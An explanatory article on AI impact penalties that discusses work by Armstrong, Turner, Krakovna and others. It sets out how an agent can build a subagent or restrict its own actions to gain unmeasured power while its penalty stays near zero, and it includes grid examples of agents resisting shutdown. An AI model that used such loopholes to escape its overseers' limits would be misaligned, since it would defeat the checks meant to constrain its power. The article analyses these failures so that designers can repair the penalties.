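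Armstrong calculates that building the subagent is worthwhile whenever walking to the blue button would take over three moves longer than building, because the subagent needs two moves to reach the glowing square and one to teleport. If the corridor takes 100 moves to walk and building takes five, the agent gets $0.9^8 \approx 0.430$ by building and about 0.00003 by walking. The agent incurs no penalty, even though the world now contains a robot that can go anywhere. Armstrong presents the example mainly for the stepwise baseline, but says that the approach also works with the inaction baseline, though assembling a suitable subagent may then be easier or harder, especially in a world where other things are changing.

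The subagent can also keep the agent from being penalised. If the penalty covers only increases in power, the subagent can take the agent apart, with the agent's help, because a dismantled agent has no power left to be penalised. If the penalty also covers decreases, the subagent can first commit to teleporting to the red button two turns after the agent asks. The agent never asks, but being able to ask preserves its attainable utility. If the task required the agent itself to be on the blue button, Armstrong suggests that the subagent could suitably cripple the agent and then carry it there.

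This works even if the subagent has exactly the same goal as the agent, including the penalty, as Armstrong explains in the discussion under the post. The penalty still refers to the first agent's power, so what means "don't become too powerful" for the first agent means "don't let that other robot become too powerful" for the subagent. The subagent's version is much easier to satisfy, particularly when the other robot is cooperating.

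Turner, whose penalty the example targeted, was glad to have the argument written up. He called the gap between an agent's measured power and its actual power the main open challenge in impact measurement. He also thought it should be possible to define an agent's own power robustly, because he blamed the fault on a design choice rather than the difficulty of specifying human values.

Turner's reservation was that Armstrong had enlarged the agent's set of actions without saying so. The description of the world lists moving, handling nearby objects and doing nothing. The argument also requires that the agent can make requests of the subagent and give it programs that respond to past events as well as the present state. Turner considered this step valid but wanted it stated openly. Armstrong replied that the ability to manipulate anything in the neighbouring squares already included these abilities.

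Adding the actions explicitly doesn't fix the penalty. Attainable utility would then have to account for every plan in which the agent builds a machine to reach the red button for it, in both the baseline and current states. But an agent two moves from a glowing square can already reach the red button in three moves, and building a machine would only slow it down, so its attainable utility is $0.729\,\Omega$ with or without the extra actions. The extra actions do change what the agent can do about the blue button, but the auxiliary reward doesn't measure that.

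## The general argument: a limit on ability becomes a limit on conduct

Armstrong designed the red-button and teleporter grids so that a subagent would help, and the penalty might do better in other worlds. *Subagents and impact measures*, the series of posts that contains both grids, also includes a proof that doesn't depend on the layout. The proof covers value-difference penalties that use the inaction baseline and measure the best the agent could do. Whether such a penalty still limits an agent with a subagent depends on whether it counts losses or gains.

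### The agent's power and the pair's power

Let $v_x(s, \pi)$ be how well the agent does, as measured by the source of value $x$, if it starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. The maximum over all policies is $V_x(s)$, which is the attainable utility when $x$ is an auxiliary reward.

Once there is a subagent, the result also depends on what the subagent does. The agent has programmed it, so its behaviour is a fixed response to the agent's. If the agent follows $\pi_A$, the subagent follows $\sigma(\pi_A)$. In the red-button grid, for example, $\sigma$ makes the subagent stand still if the agent heads for the red button and walk to the blue one otherwise. The agent's excess power is then

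$$P^{A}_x(s_t) = \max_{\pi_A} v_x\bigl(s_t, [\pi_A, \sigma(\pi_A)]\bigr) - V_x(s'_t)$$

where the square brackets hold the policies of the agent and the subagent. The last term is what the agent could achieve in the baseline state, where it has built nothing. The agent can't influence that number.

The excess power of the pair is

$$P^{A,S}_x(s_t) = \max_{\pi_A,\, \pi_S} v_x\bigl(s_t, [\pi_A, \pi_S]\bigr) - V_x(s'_t)$$

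This is how far the two could exceed the baseline if both cared only about $x$. It is never smaller than the agent's excess power, because $\pi_S$ can always be the programmed response $\sigma(\pi_A)$. The second maximum therefore covers every combination the first does, and usually many more.

When the subagent stands one move from the red button and the agent is still at its starting square, the agent's attainable utility with $\gamma = 0.9$ is 0.430. This is the same as in the baseline state, so the agent's excess power is 0. If both robots' only goal were the red button, the subagent would step onto it next turn, so the pair's excess power is $0.9 - 0.430 = 0.470$. A designer would like to penalise the pair's excess power, but can calculate only the agent's without defining a subagent.

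### What a penalty on losses still controls

Let $D_A$ be the penalty calculated from the agent's excess power, and $D_{A,S}$ the same penalty calculated from the pair's excess power. Each is a sum of terms $w_x f(P_x)$, where every weight $w_x$ is nonnegative.

A decrease-only penalty uses $f(z) = \max(-z, 0)$, which never rises as $z$ rises. The pair's excess power is at least as large as the agent's for every $x$, so

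$$D_{A,S} \le D_A$$

An agent that keeps its own penalty low therefore also keeps the pair's penalty low, and the designer never has to identify the subagent. This holds for relative reachability and any other decrease-only measure of the same form.

*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* has a grid that tests this. The red button is now 15 moves from the agent, so the baseline attainable utility is $0.9^{15} \approx 0.206$. The subagent has no legs, and the agent can make it mobile only by giving up its own. Suppose the agent gives up its legs, and the subagent then walks straight to the blue button whatever the agent does. The agent can no longer get the red button pressed, so its attainable utility falls to 0 and it incurs a penalty of 0.206. The subagent might still be able to reach the red button in 15 moves. In that case the pair has lost nothing, and the penalty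 on the agent is stricter than a penalty on the pair would be.

The agent could program the subagent to visit the red button within 15 moves, but then the subagent wouldn't go straight to the blue one. The agent does better to keep the subagent obedient. As long as the agent could order it onto the red button in time, the agent's attainable utility doesn't fall, and the subagent can walk past the button without pressing it. Penalizing losses therefore gives the agent a reason to keep command of its subagent, which it would have a reason to give up if gains were penalized.

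### What a penalty on gains still controls

An increase-only penalty uses $f(z) = \max(z, 0)$, which never falls as $z$ rises. The inequality now runs the other way:

$$D_{A,S} \ge D_A$$

The agent's penalty is only a lower limit on the penalty for the agent and subagent together. When the subagent is beside the red button, $D_A$ is 0 and $D_{A,S}$ is 0.470. With several auxiliary rewards, the pair could exceed the baseline on all of them without the agent incurring a penalty.

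The penalty does still limit what the two robots do. Let $\pi_A$ now be the policy that the agent really follows. Excess power is calculated from the agent's best policy for $x$, and its real policy can't do better than that, so

$$v_x\bigl(s_t, [\pi_A, \sigma(\pi_A)]\bigr) - V_x(s'_t) \le P^{A}_x(s_t)$$

The left side is the reward of kind $x$ that the two robots will actually collect, minus the baseline value. If we apply $f$ to both sides and add up the results, we get $d_A \le D_A$, where $d_A$ is a penalty on actual results. If the subagent is on its way to the blue button and will never press the red one, the left side is $0 - 0.430$ and $d_A$ is 0.

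The penalty limits how soon a lone agent could press the red button, but once the agent has a subagent, it limits only whether and how soon one of them will. In the discussion under *Appendix*, Armstrong described the original penalty as an instruction not to let the expected auxiliary reward change "under the assumption that A will be an R-maximiser", an assumption that the subagent in effect removes.

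The difference shows most clearly with an auxiliary reward that a robot can trigger or avoid at the last moment. Armstrong takes the grid with the red button in the short corridor and changes the reward so that it is given only if a robot stays on the button for an odd number of turns. The agent programs a subagent to walk down the corridor and stay on the button for two turns, so the auxiliary reward is never given and the agent incurs no penalty. If building the subagent takes five moves and the blue button is nine moves away, the task reward arrives on move 15 and is worth about 0.206. Sending the subagent by the long corridor would yield 0.031.

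The agent can't do the same thing itself without a penalty. As it approaches the button, its attainable utility rises, because an agent that wanted the auxiliary reward would stay for one turn and leave. The rise is the same even though the agent intends to stay for two turns.

A limit on conduct also misses power that a subagent holds but doesn't use. In the earlier example, where the reward is for entering a locked store-room, the agent would incur no penalty if a subagent kept the key, as long as the subagent wasn't going to enter and wouldn't enter if asked.

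### Penalising changes in both directions

The two-sided penalty splits into the increase-only and decrease-only penalties, because

$$|z| = \max(z, 0) + \max(-z, 0)$$

Each half behaves as it does alone, so a two-sided penalty on the agent gives

$$d_A^{\text{increase}} + D_{A,S}^{\text{decrease}} \le D_A^{\text{two-sided}}$$

The pair is penalized if it becomes much less able than the baseline, but it can become far more able without penalty as long as it doesn't use the extra ability to collect auxiliary reward.

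In the first red-button grid, the decrease-only half adds nothing during the subagent's walk, because the agent stays intact at its starting square. It matters when the agent loses some of its own abilities by building the subagent.

Armstrong combines the two cases in a grid where the agent starts eight moves from the red button and has to give its only legs to the subagent. The subagent must then stay within eight moves of the button and, when asked to go there, take exactly eight turns to arrive. If it is three moves away, for example, it can wait five turns and then walk. The agent's attainable utility is therefore $0.9^8$, as in the baseline, so the penalty is zero. The pair's attainable utility is $0.9^3 = 0.729$, because the subagent could have gone at once, so their excess power is 0.299.

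He compares this with an auxiliary reward for the cash he carries. He could keep that amount low by spending the cash, while still carrying a bank card that would let him withdraw more.

### The results for the inaction baseline

Armstrong's summary gives these results for the inaction baseline.

| Penalty | Changes it counts | Can the agent build a suitable subagent? | Does the subagent neutralise the penalty? |
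|---|---|---|---|
| Any indexical measure | losses | depends on the measure | no |
| Any indexical measure | gains | depends on the measure | mostly |
| Relative reachability | losses | yes | no |
| Attainable utility | both | probably | mostly |

The answer is also "no" for measures that count events in the world, whoever causes them. One commenter had expected attainable utility to avoid the problem under this baseline, as relative reachability does. The difference, which the proof explains, comes from the function $f$ and would remain even if the two measures used the same sources of value.

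Turner and Armstrong discussed whether the difference might be more superficial. Replacing the auxiliary rewards with one reward for each state would make attainable utility close to reachability. Formally, both measures have the same problem, which is that the pair's excess power can be larger than the agent's. But unmeasured extra power does no harm to the purpose of relative reachability, which is to keep options open, while it defeats one purpose of attainable utility, which is to keep power low. The discussion also raised the complication that a real agent can't observe the whole world, so it would be limiting changes in what it believes it can reach.

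Swapping the functions also swaps the problems that come with them. The two-sided version of relative reachability that Krakovna and colleagues tested passed the off-switch test, but Armstrong's proof shows that it doesn't bound the gains of the agent and its subagent. The decrease-only version failed that test, though its guarantee still holds when the agent builds a subagent.

Armstrong wrote that the opposite result would have been better for low impact. He was also surprised that half of Turner's penalty survived, because he hadn't expected any restriction on losing power to be unhackable.

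### What "mostly" assumes about the agent

The inequalities hold whatever the agent's ability. They show that an increase-only penalty on the agent doesn't guarantee any limit on the pair's power, but not that an agent in a given world could build a subagent that takes advantage of this. The "probably" and "mostly" in the table rest on Armstrong's judgement of what a capable agent could arrange.

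He supports that judgement with a general construction:

1. The subagent disables the agent, with the agent's help, until the agent can only do nothing or send a request. There is one request for each auxiliary reward, meaning "please increase this".
2. As long as the agent is silent, the subagent never lets the expected value of any auxiliary reward rise above its baseline.
3. If the agent did send a request, the subagent would be able to raise that reward to the baseline or higher.
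4. The agent stays silent for the rest of the run.

In step 3, the subagent can promise a response that exactly reaches the baseline. The agent's attainable utility then equals the baseline value for every auxiliary reward, so even a two-sided penalty is zero. The subagent can still gain any amount of power, and more power makes the arrangement easier because the subagent is better able to keep its promises.

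In the extreme version, the agent sits in a box inside the subagent, which has promised to obey it in circumstances that will never arise. The original agent was subject to the penalty $D_A$, but the subagent is subject only to the weaker penalty $d_A$. Armstrong describes this subagent as the agent itself with fewer restrictions.

The construction works only if the agent can reach this arrangement without incurring a large penalty on the way, and if the subagent knows the baseline value of every auxiliary reward at every later step. The responses can also interfere with one another. If a request for one reward also raised another above its baseline, the agent's attainable utility for the second reward would rise too, because the agent could get it by sending the first request. With thirty auxiliary rewards, the subagent must choose thirty responses that don't interfere in this way.

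Armstrong acknowledges that a subagent would have to satisfy many constraints, especially with a large set of rewards. He still expects a capable agent to find a way, since he, a human, had already found ways to program subagents that avoid the penalty in some cases. A real agent would have many more actions to choose from than a robot in a grid, and the subagent could use its own intelligence to satisfy several constraints at once. The subagent also doesn't need to eliminate the penalty. Almost anything useful the agent does will probably incur some penalty, so a subagent is worth building if it reduces the total.

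Armstrong argues that the loophole depends on whether the agent is smart enough to construct a subagent that has no impact, since an ordinary subagent may well have one. He was correcting a reader of *Appendix*, who had summarised the loophole as applying when an auxiliary reward doesn't benefit from having two agents pursue it. If Armstrong is right, the penalty would be least reliable for the most capable agents, whose power designers most want to limit. Naiff and Goel agree that the restrictions on the subagent are loose.

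The value of the remaining limit on conduct is also debatable. If the auxiliary rewards covered a great many facts about the world, from air pressure to share prices, a subagent could hardly expand its influence without changing some of them. Armstrong expected ordinary auxiliary rewards to be much less sensitive, so that a subagent could first become powerful without affecting them and then control their values directly. Turner noted that the rewards might be quite different, such as all linear functions of the pixels in the agent's camera. A limit on those would restrict what the camera records but do little to restrict a subagent working out of view.

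The guarantee against losses assumes that the agent calculates its abilities correctly, so the proof doesn't cover an agent that tampers with the measurement. Turner thought an agent could get around both attainable utility and relative reachability with a "delusion box", a device that keeps the measured values constant by controlling what the agent observes.

### The same effect without a subagent

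Naiff and Goel regard subagents as a symptom of a more general problem, which Armstrong describes as an agent restricting its own future choices. The agent might restrict itself physically, through its program, or by closing off some future possibility. A subagent is convenient for this because the agent can finely adjust the subagent's behaviour, but the agent can also restrict itself without one.

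Suppose the agent in the red-button grid can stop itself from turning while it walks. It then goes down the short corridor, past the red button, and reaches the blue one in nine moves. Because it can't turn south beside the red button, its excess power there isn't positive, and a penalty on increases alone is zero. This plan has a value of 0.387, compared with 0.229 for building a subagent in five moves and 0.052 for the detour.

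Armstrong gives a fuller example in a second grid. The direct route from the start to the blue button takes eight moves. The red button is three squares south of the route's midpoint, so the agent is seven moves from it at the start, three at the midpoint and seven again at the blue button. A detour to the blue button takes 46 moves and takes the agent as far as 30 moves from the red button before bringing it back to seven. Pressing the blue button for the first time gives a reward of 1, and pressing the red button for the first time gives an auxiliary reward of 1.

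If the agent does nothing, it stays seven moves from the red button. The baseline value is therefore always $\gamma^7$, and the two-sided penalty at a distance of $n$ moves is

$$\lvert \gamma^n - \gamma^7 \rvert$$

before weighting. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and the penalty after move $t$ discounted by $0.9^t$, the direct route costs

$$\sum_{t=1}^{4} 0.9^t(0.9^{7-t} - 0.9^7) + \sum_{t=5}^{7} 0.9^t(0.9^{t-1} - 0.9^7) \approx 0.62$$

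times the penalty weight $\beta$. The first sum covers the approach to the midpoint and the second covers the walk away from it. On arrival the agent is seven moves from the red button again, so it can stay on the blue button without further penalty.

Now suppose the agent can disable its "south" action for the first eleven turns without penalty. It does so and walks the direct route as before. After the seventh move, the red button would normally be six moves away. But "south" is blocked for four more turns, and the agent must then make three moves south, so it needs seven. At every other point on the route it also needs at least seven moves, so its attainable utility never exceeds the baseline.

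This block works only against an increase-only penalty. At the midpoint the agent would need ten moves to reach the red button, and it would incur a two-sided penalty for that loss. It can avoid the penalty for both gains and losses with a more precise restriction, in which it makes itself wait before it can turn towards the red button, just long enough that the journey always takes seven moves. At the midpoint it would have to wait for four turns.

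| Plan | Moves to the blue button | Value with an increase-only penalty | Value with a two-sided penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 8 | $0.430 - 0.62\beta$ | $0.430 - 0.62\beta$ |
| Detour | 46 | 0.008 | $0.008 - 2.16\beta$ |
| Direct route with "south" blocked for eleven turns | 8 | 0.430 | $0.430 - 0.64\beta$ |
| Direct route with the adjusted delay | 8 | 0.430 | 0.430 |

With a penalty weight of 1, an unrestricted agent takes the detour and gets 0.008 if the penalty is increase-only, but stays where it is and gets 0 if the penalty is two-sided. The right restriction raises either result to 0.430, and the agent then passes as close to the red button as it would with no penalty.

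### Time inconsistency and what removes it

Armstrong calls this agent time-inconsistent, meaning that it would give up some reward now to limit its own choices later. He considers this a fault because someone could take that reward for imposing the restriction and give the agent nothing of value in return. In the example, with a weight of 1, the agent would give up as much as about 0.42 in reward to be blocked from moving south, although it never intended to go south.

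Economists usually discuss a different cause, which is discounting the future at a rate that isn't constant. As Strack and Taubinsky recount, Strotz asked in 1955 whether someone who plans their future consumption will keep to the plan if they are free to reconsider it later. People who discount at a changing rate often won't. Armstrong's agent limits its later choices only because the penalty depends on what it could do if it had a different goal. It discounts at a constant rate, and it has no temptation to guard against, since its later self would never choose the red button.

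Rohin Shah replied that a penalty like Turner's defines a reward that depends on the state, and agents with such rewards are normally time-consistent. The inconsistency appears because Armstrong treats the restriction as outside the model. If the state instead includes a variable recording whether "south" is blocked, then blocking it is an ordinary action that leads to a different state, and the agent plans to enter that state and keeps to its plan.

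But its behaviour is the same. It blocks "south", walks the direct route and incurs no penalty. Shah restated the problem by saying that the reward now depends on whether the agent has restricted its actions, which intuitively nobody wants. The inconsistency is gone, but the agent can still reduce its penalty by restricting itself.

Armstrong's *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* reaches the same conclusion. It treats the penalty as a function of the environment, the agent's available actions, the current state and the baseline state. Under the inaction baseline, the agent's real behaviour has no effect on the baseline state. If the penalty also didn't depend on the available actions, as with a fixed penalty for breaking a vase, the agent would have no reason to remove any of them. Attainable utility does depend on them, because it takes a maximum over what the agent can do. One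 can model a blocked move south as a smaller set of actions, or as a state in which moving south has the same effect as a no-op. The two models are almost the same, but only the first counts as time-inconsistent.

A commenter on that post asked whether free self-restriction makes sense. They argued that if an agent can break its own legs but the model doesn't list this as an action, the model is wrong, which is a separate problem from a badly chosen reward. The criticism of the word "free" is fair, but adding the action to the model and subtracting reward for taking it doesn't by itself remove the incentive. In the example, the restriction would still be worthwhile at a weight of 1 if the amount subtracted were below about 0.42.

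The same commenter pointed out that the trick depends on what calculates the penalty. A program outside the agent could calculate attainable utility as if the agent had never restricted itself, so the block on "south" would have no effect on the penalty. If the program does take restrictions into account, the agent needs a way to report them, and the agent might use the same channel to promise that it will follow only the plan with the lowest penalty. A program that accepted this promise would leave every other plan out of its calculation, and the penalty would no longer measure what the agent could do.

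Ignoring all restrictions guards better against gains in power, but it would treat an agent that had really lost its legs as able to walk, so a penalty on losses would miss the damage. The designer would have to decide which restrictions are real, much as they would have to decide whether a subagent could have gone south when a boulder couldn't. Ignoring restrictions also wouldn't stop an agent that builds a subagent and leaves its own abilities intact, as in the first red-button grid, because that agent has no restriction for the program to ignore.

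## Repairs to the penalty and what each leaves open

The loophole depends on a penalty that compares one agent's abilities with those it would have in a baseline state. A designer could try to close it by choosing another baseline, measuring a different ability, or counting events in the world instead of measuring abilities. Armstrong, Turner, Krakovna and several commenters debated most of these options in early 2020, and every option they discussed leaves the agent a way to gain power.

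### The stepwise baseline and the idle agent

The stepwise inaction baseline was the favourite at the time because it prevents offsetting, but it handles subagents worse than the inaction baseline does. Armstrong's proof, in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, is short:

1. Once the subagent is running, the agent takes nothing but no-ops.
2. The baseline replaces the agent's last action with a no-op, which now changes nothing, so $s_t = s'_t$.
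3. The difference between a state and itself is zero, and so is the penalty.

This holds for the rest of the run, whatever the subagent does. The proof doesn't use attainable utility, so it applies to every deviation measure, including relative reachability. In a random environment, $s_t$ and $s'_t$ can differ by chance, and Armstrong notes that the penalty then partly measures how random the environment is.

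Only the penalties for building the subagent still matter. In the red-button grid, the agent can avoid these by programming the subagent to stand still for its first two turns. The agent's quickest way to the red button is still to walk there itself, so its attainable utility doesn't change when it switches the subagent on. After two turns the subagent can go anywhere, even onto the red button, a move the inaction baseline would have discouraged.

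The stepwise baseline also penalises an agent less for walking down the short corridor itself, because it counts each step towards the red button only once. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the total penalty for the seven moves towards the button is about $0.30\beta$, compared with $0.99\beta$ under the inaction baseline. Walking is therefore worth $0.387 - 0.30\beta$ under the stepwise baseline. Building a subagent in five moves is worth 0.229 and incurs no penalty, so it is the better plan once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.53.

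### Whether rollouts catch the subagent

Krakovna replied that there was little point in studying the stepwise baseline without inaction rollouts, because it then misses all delayed effects, with or without subagents. With rollouts, a newly switched-on subagent exists and acts in only one of the two simulated runs of no-ops. The agent can therefore be penalized, when it creates the subagent, for whatever the subagent goes on to do.

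Krakovna gave two reasons why rollouts miss the subagent in the teleporter example: the auxiliary reward counts only the agent itself pressing the red button, and the subagent never goes to that button. If the reward counted any robot pressing the button and the subagent did press it, the rollout would show this. So the agent escapes the penalty only for subagents that achieve no auxiliary reward, which she thought limits the problem.

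Armstrong agreed that rollouts bring back part of the constraint. In his view, they turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline that starts when the agent creates the subagent. His earlier result then applies, so a limit on what the agent could do becomes a limit on what the subagent will do. This means the subagent can't press the red button, but it can still gain the ability to teleport.

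Krakovna suggested choosing auxiliary rewards that a subagent would inevitably achieve, such as a reward for being in any state except the one just before the subagent existed. If nothing else in the world moves, a run of no-ops without the subagent stays in that state, while a run with the subagent leaves it. Armstrong objected that this requires a general definition of a subagent, a problem he felt was unsolvable. Krakovna answered that the program only has to recognise one state, which can be the starting state.

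She seems right about that, but the same reward would count against an agent that moves a chair, because moving the chair also changes the state. The reward gives the agent no particular reason to prefer moving chairs to building subagents. This is close to Armstrong's other objection, that a penalty for building a subagent is not enough if every other useful plan has a higher one. Since a subagent can control the auxiliary rewards very finely, building one might be the way to do the task with the lowest penalty. Krakovna agreed that the penalty for building a subagent should be compared with the penalties for other plans, and said she had only wanted to show that creating a subagent doesn't avoid penalties.

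Krakovna also pointed out that rollouts can give the agent a new reason to build another system to act for it. On a winding road, the rollout predicts a crash whenever the agent does nothing, so the agent incurs a penalty each time it turns the wheel. Suppose the road has fifty bends and steering round each one adds 0.1 to the penalty, for a total of 5. If the agent builds an autopilot instead, the rollout compares a car that stays on the road with one that crashes, and the agent might incur the 0.1 penalty only once. After that it does nothing, so the two simulated runs are identical and there is no further penalty. Krakovna regarded this as a general fault in inaction rollouts that needs to be fixed.

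One apparent fix is to simulate a sensible default, such as following the road, in place of the no-ops. Armstrong showed that this can remove the constraint on the subagent altogether. The agent programs the subagent to keep the agent's abilities at their baseline level if the agent follows the default, and to act without restriction otherwise. The agent then does nothing. In the simulated runs, the subagent keeps the agent's abilities at baseline, but the real subagent is unrestricted because the agent isn't following the default.

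In an early version of this argument, the rollouts still used no-ops and the agent signalled to the subagent by spinning on the spot. A commenter called Gurkenglas noticed that in a simulated run beginning with a spin, the subagent would go everywhere, so the agent would be penalized for spinning. Armstrong corrected the post. The lesson is to use the same policy for the baseline and the rollouts, which with an idle agent amounts to an inaction baseline again.

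### Penalising the ability to do the task

Turner proposed a different repair at the end of February 2020. He started with an auxiliary reward of 1 for every step on which the agent is switched on. He considered this a good stand-in for power, since collecting resources and avoiding shutdown both make an agent better able to survive. But a clever agent could build a subagent that keeps the agent's measured ability to survive constant while greatly increasing the agent's ability to do its own task.

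Turner responded by using the task reward $R$ as the auxiliary reward. An agent seeks power to do better at its own goal, so penalizing it for becoming better at that goal should remove the motive. He then made three more changes. To describe them, let $V_a$ be the agent's expected attainable utility for $R$ after action $a$, and $V_\varnothing$ the same quantity after a no-op. Let $Q_R(s,a)$ be the immediate reward for $a$ plus $\gamma V_a$.

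Using the task reward $R$ in Turner's earlier penalty gives $\lambda\,\frac{\lvert Q_R(s,a) - Q_R(s,\varnothing)\rvert}{Q_R(s,\varnothing)}$. This penalises the agent for the reward it collects now as well as for its ability to collect more later. Turner therefore dropped the immediate reward from the comparison and used $V_a - V_\varnothing$. The researcher Evan Hubinger pointed out that the revised penalty is safe only if collecting as much reward as possible in a single step is safe.

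The next change concerns the divisor. As an agent becomes more capable, $Q_R(s,\varnothing)$ grows and the penalty shrinks, although Turner thought the last gains were the most worrying. An agent might get from 0.5 to 0.9 of the maximum by being more useful to its designers, whereas getting from 0.9 to 0.99 probably means taking power away from people. He replaced the divisor with $V_R(s) - Q_R(s,\varnothing)$, which is what the agent loses by doing nothing for one turn. (If this is zero, because doing nothing is already optimal, the agent simply does nothing.) Finally, he stopped counting decreases, since a cautious plan often leaves the agent less able to pursue $R$. The result is

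$$\lambda\,\frac{\max(V_a - V_\varnothing,\; 0)}{V_R(s) - Q_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

For example, suppose a robot is three moves from a goal worth 1, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and no reward along the way. Moving one step forward raises its attainable utility from 0.729 to 0.81, and a no-op leaves it at 0.729.

| Version of the penalty | Calculation | Penalty for the move |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward as the auxiliary reward | (0.729 − 0.656) / 0.656 | $0.11\lambda$ |
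| Immediate reward left out | (0.81 − 0.729) / 0.656 | $0.12\lambda$ |
| Divided by the loss from idling | (0.81 − 0.729) / (0.729 − 0.656) | $1.11\lambda$ |
| Only increases counted | same as above | $1.11\lambda$ |

An obvious worry is that the agent doesn't maximise $R$. It maximises $R$ minus the penalty, so it might become much better at the penalised goal while its ability to pursue $R$ stays put. Turner's argument against this is that the penalty is never negative. Under any policy the agent collects at most as much penalised reward as plain reward, and so the same is true of the best policy:

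$$V_{R-\text{penalty}}(s) \le V_R(s) \quad \text{for every state } s$$

Keeping $V_R$ low therefore also keeps the upper bound on the penalised value low. But the agent may start well below this bound. If $V_R$ is 0.8 and penalties reduce the penalised value to 0.1, an agent that finds a way to cancel its future penalties can go from 0.1 to almost 0.8 without any change in $V_R$. Turner mentioned this gap in a footnote and did not consider it a serious problem, but a subagent can exploit it.

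### What the new formula rewards

Turner tested the formula in Correction, the grid where the agent has to disable its off switch to finish the task. The agent resisted shutdown only at weights up to 0.125, whereas with his earlier penalty and a one-step comparison it had resisted at any weight up to 1. This is an improvement because a designer who starts with a high weight can lower it further before the agent becomes dangerous.

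The improvement may have little to do with the off switch. Rohin Shah worked out that when rewards depend only on the state, each step along the best route to $R$ incurs the same penalty, $\lambda/\gamma$, whatever the task is. The robot's $1.11\lambda$ is an example. If a route has eight such steps and little discounting, the penalties outweigh a reward of 1 once $\lambda$ exceeds about one eighth. A route of roughly that length should therefore produce a threshold of about 0.125, with or without a switch on it.

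Shah's broader objection was that the formula penalises doing the task well, whether or not this involves gaining power. He also considered the case where the divisor is constant and a no-op changes nothing. The agent is then penalised for being in good states, in proportion to how good they are for $R$. He thought this was closer to satisficing (settling for a good enough result) or quantilization (picking at random from the better options) than to measuring power, and he preferred those methods because they are simpler.

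Turner illustrated his goal with a factory manager who must make many paperclips this month but will lose the job if the owner finds any new production capacity. The manager can still plan ahead and prevent problems. Shah asked whether this manager may repair machines, make the staff work longer hours, or switch to a steel that causes fewer defects. Shah didn't know which of these count as increasing capacity, and he had even less idea what it would mean to cure cancer without becoming more able to cure cancer. Turner called these good questions but still felt the idea had some merit.

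Krakovna objected that the penalty now directly opposes the task, so the agent will probably either do nothing or simply maximise $R$, depending on the penalty's weight. She also doubted that the penalty covers the right disasters. In her example, an AI designs new viruses in a laboratory and lets one escape. The AI incurs no penalty for the pandemic, because the pandemic doesn't help it design viruses, but it does incur one for reading biology textbooks. Turner and colleagues had some evidence of the same weakness in SafeLife, the larger test world based on the Game of Life. When they used the task reward as the auxiliary reward, the agent caused about as many side effects as an agent with no penalty.

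Turner replied that he was thinking of superintelligent agents, for which he considered power-seeking the main danger, and that the approach was wildly inappropriate for SafeLife. He accepted that the equations didn't work as well as he would like. Krakovna wanted a test in which the agent could put a strawberry on a plate, put it there while taking over the world, or do nothing. With a good penalty, there should be some weight at which the agent puts the strawberry on the plate without taking over, so that lowering the weight doesn't move it straight from doing nothing to taking over.

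### A pause that costs nothing

Turner's formula compares an action with one turn of inaction, so an idle agent incurs no penalty, just as under the plain stepwise baseline. In the red-button grid, the agent is nine moves from the blue button. If it walks, each of the first eight moves incurs a penalty of $1.11\lambda$, for a total of about $5.7\lambda$ after discounting. If it builds a subagent that also needs nine moves, the agent's attainable utility for the blue button stays at 0.387 throughout, because it could always stop building and walk. It therefore incurs no penalty for building or for idling afterwards. Walking is worth $0.387 - 5.7\lambda$ and building is worth 0.229, so building is better at any penalty weight $\lambda$ above about 0.03.

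Turner was aware of this kind of incentive. He wrote in another footnote that the agent might build a subagent to smooth out small changes in its attainable utility, and that the incentive to commit to inaction as soon as possible was probably one of the main remaining problems. He didn't see why the agent would need an all-powerful subagent for this, since it could do so in many other ways.

The case is harder when building the subagent is close to the best plan for the task, because each turn of building brings the reward nearer and the formula counts this as an increase. A commenter named Ofer found a way around this, which Armstrong described to Turner in private. The agent programs the subagent to behave differently depending on when it is finished. If the agent finishes on time, the subagent holds the agent back for one turn and then starts on the task. If the agent finishes one turn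 late, the subagent starts at once.

Suppose building takes five turns and the subagent then needs nine.

| | Building finished | Subagent starts | Reward arrives | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps building | turn 5 | after a one-turn wait | turn 15 | 0.206 |
| Agent pauses for one turn | turn 6 | at once | turn 15 | 0.206 |

At every stage of the work, continuing and pausing lead to the same expected reward. The difference $V_a - V_\varnothing$ is zero, and so is the penalty. Once the subagent is running, the agent takes no-ops and never incurs a penalty again. The subagent, meanwhile, pursues $R$ with no limit on its power. (If building were exactly the best plan, the divisor would be zero as well, and Turner's rule would have the agent do nothing that turn. Armstrong assumed only that it was close to the best.)

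Turner included the objection in an appendix to his own proposal. He found it interesting that the loophole now came from the exact measurement of inaction rather than the choice of auxiliary reward. He conceded that a problem that remains after all the other improvements is probably harder, but he thought this was weak evidence. People had often said that some problem doomed his method, and each had turned out to be a design choice he could change. He cited Laplace's rule of succession, a formula that uses past outcomes to estimate how likely the next one is to be the same, and said he would be surprised if this were the problem that couldn't be solved.

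That argument depends on the new problem resembling the old ones. Armstrong then told Turner that the underlying issue was an agent's ability to restrict its own future actions, and Turner basically agreed. In a later comment, Turner said it was somewhat more likely than not that there is no clean solution, though he added that he hadn't thought about it very hard.

### Counting events instead of abilities

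Armstrong and Levinstein had proposed a measure that doesn't refer to any agent's abilities. The designer picks a very large number of facts about the world, and the AI has to leave their probabilities roughly as they would have been without the AI. They suggest facts such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io, and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They call the method "twenty billion questions" because constraining a superintelligent AI would take millions or billions of such variables.

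Let $X$ be the event that the AI switches on, and $V_w$ the list of values that all the variables take in a world $w$. Armstrong and Levinstein's example of a penalty is

$$\max_w\, \bigl\lvert P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \bigr\rvert$$

This version works poorly when there are many variables. Forty independent yes-or-no variables, each as likely to be yes as no, have about a trillion possible combinations. If the AI forces one variable to be yes every time, the probability of any given combination changes by only about one in a trillion, and the penalty is almost zero. Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions could work too. Armstrong later described the measure as the difference in the expected value of each variable. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the forced variable alone then contributes a difference of 0.5.

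Armstrong explains in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* that, with the inaction baseline, a subagent doesn't help the agent get round this penalty. The agent's actions can't affect the baseline state, and the penalty for disrupting the Shanghai stock exchange is the same whichever robot does it. The agent can still build a subagent inside its box without penalty, because nothing outside has changed yet. The agent might also want a subagent in some remote place that the variables don't cover, but it would have the same reason to go there itself.

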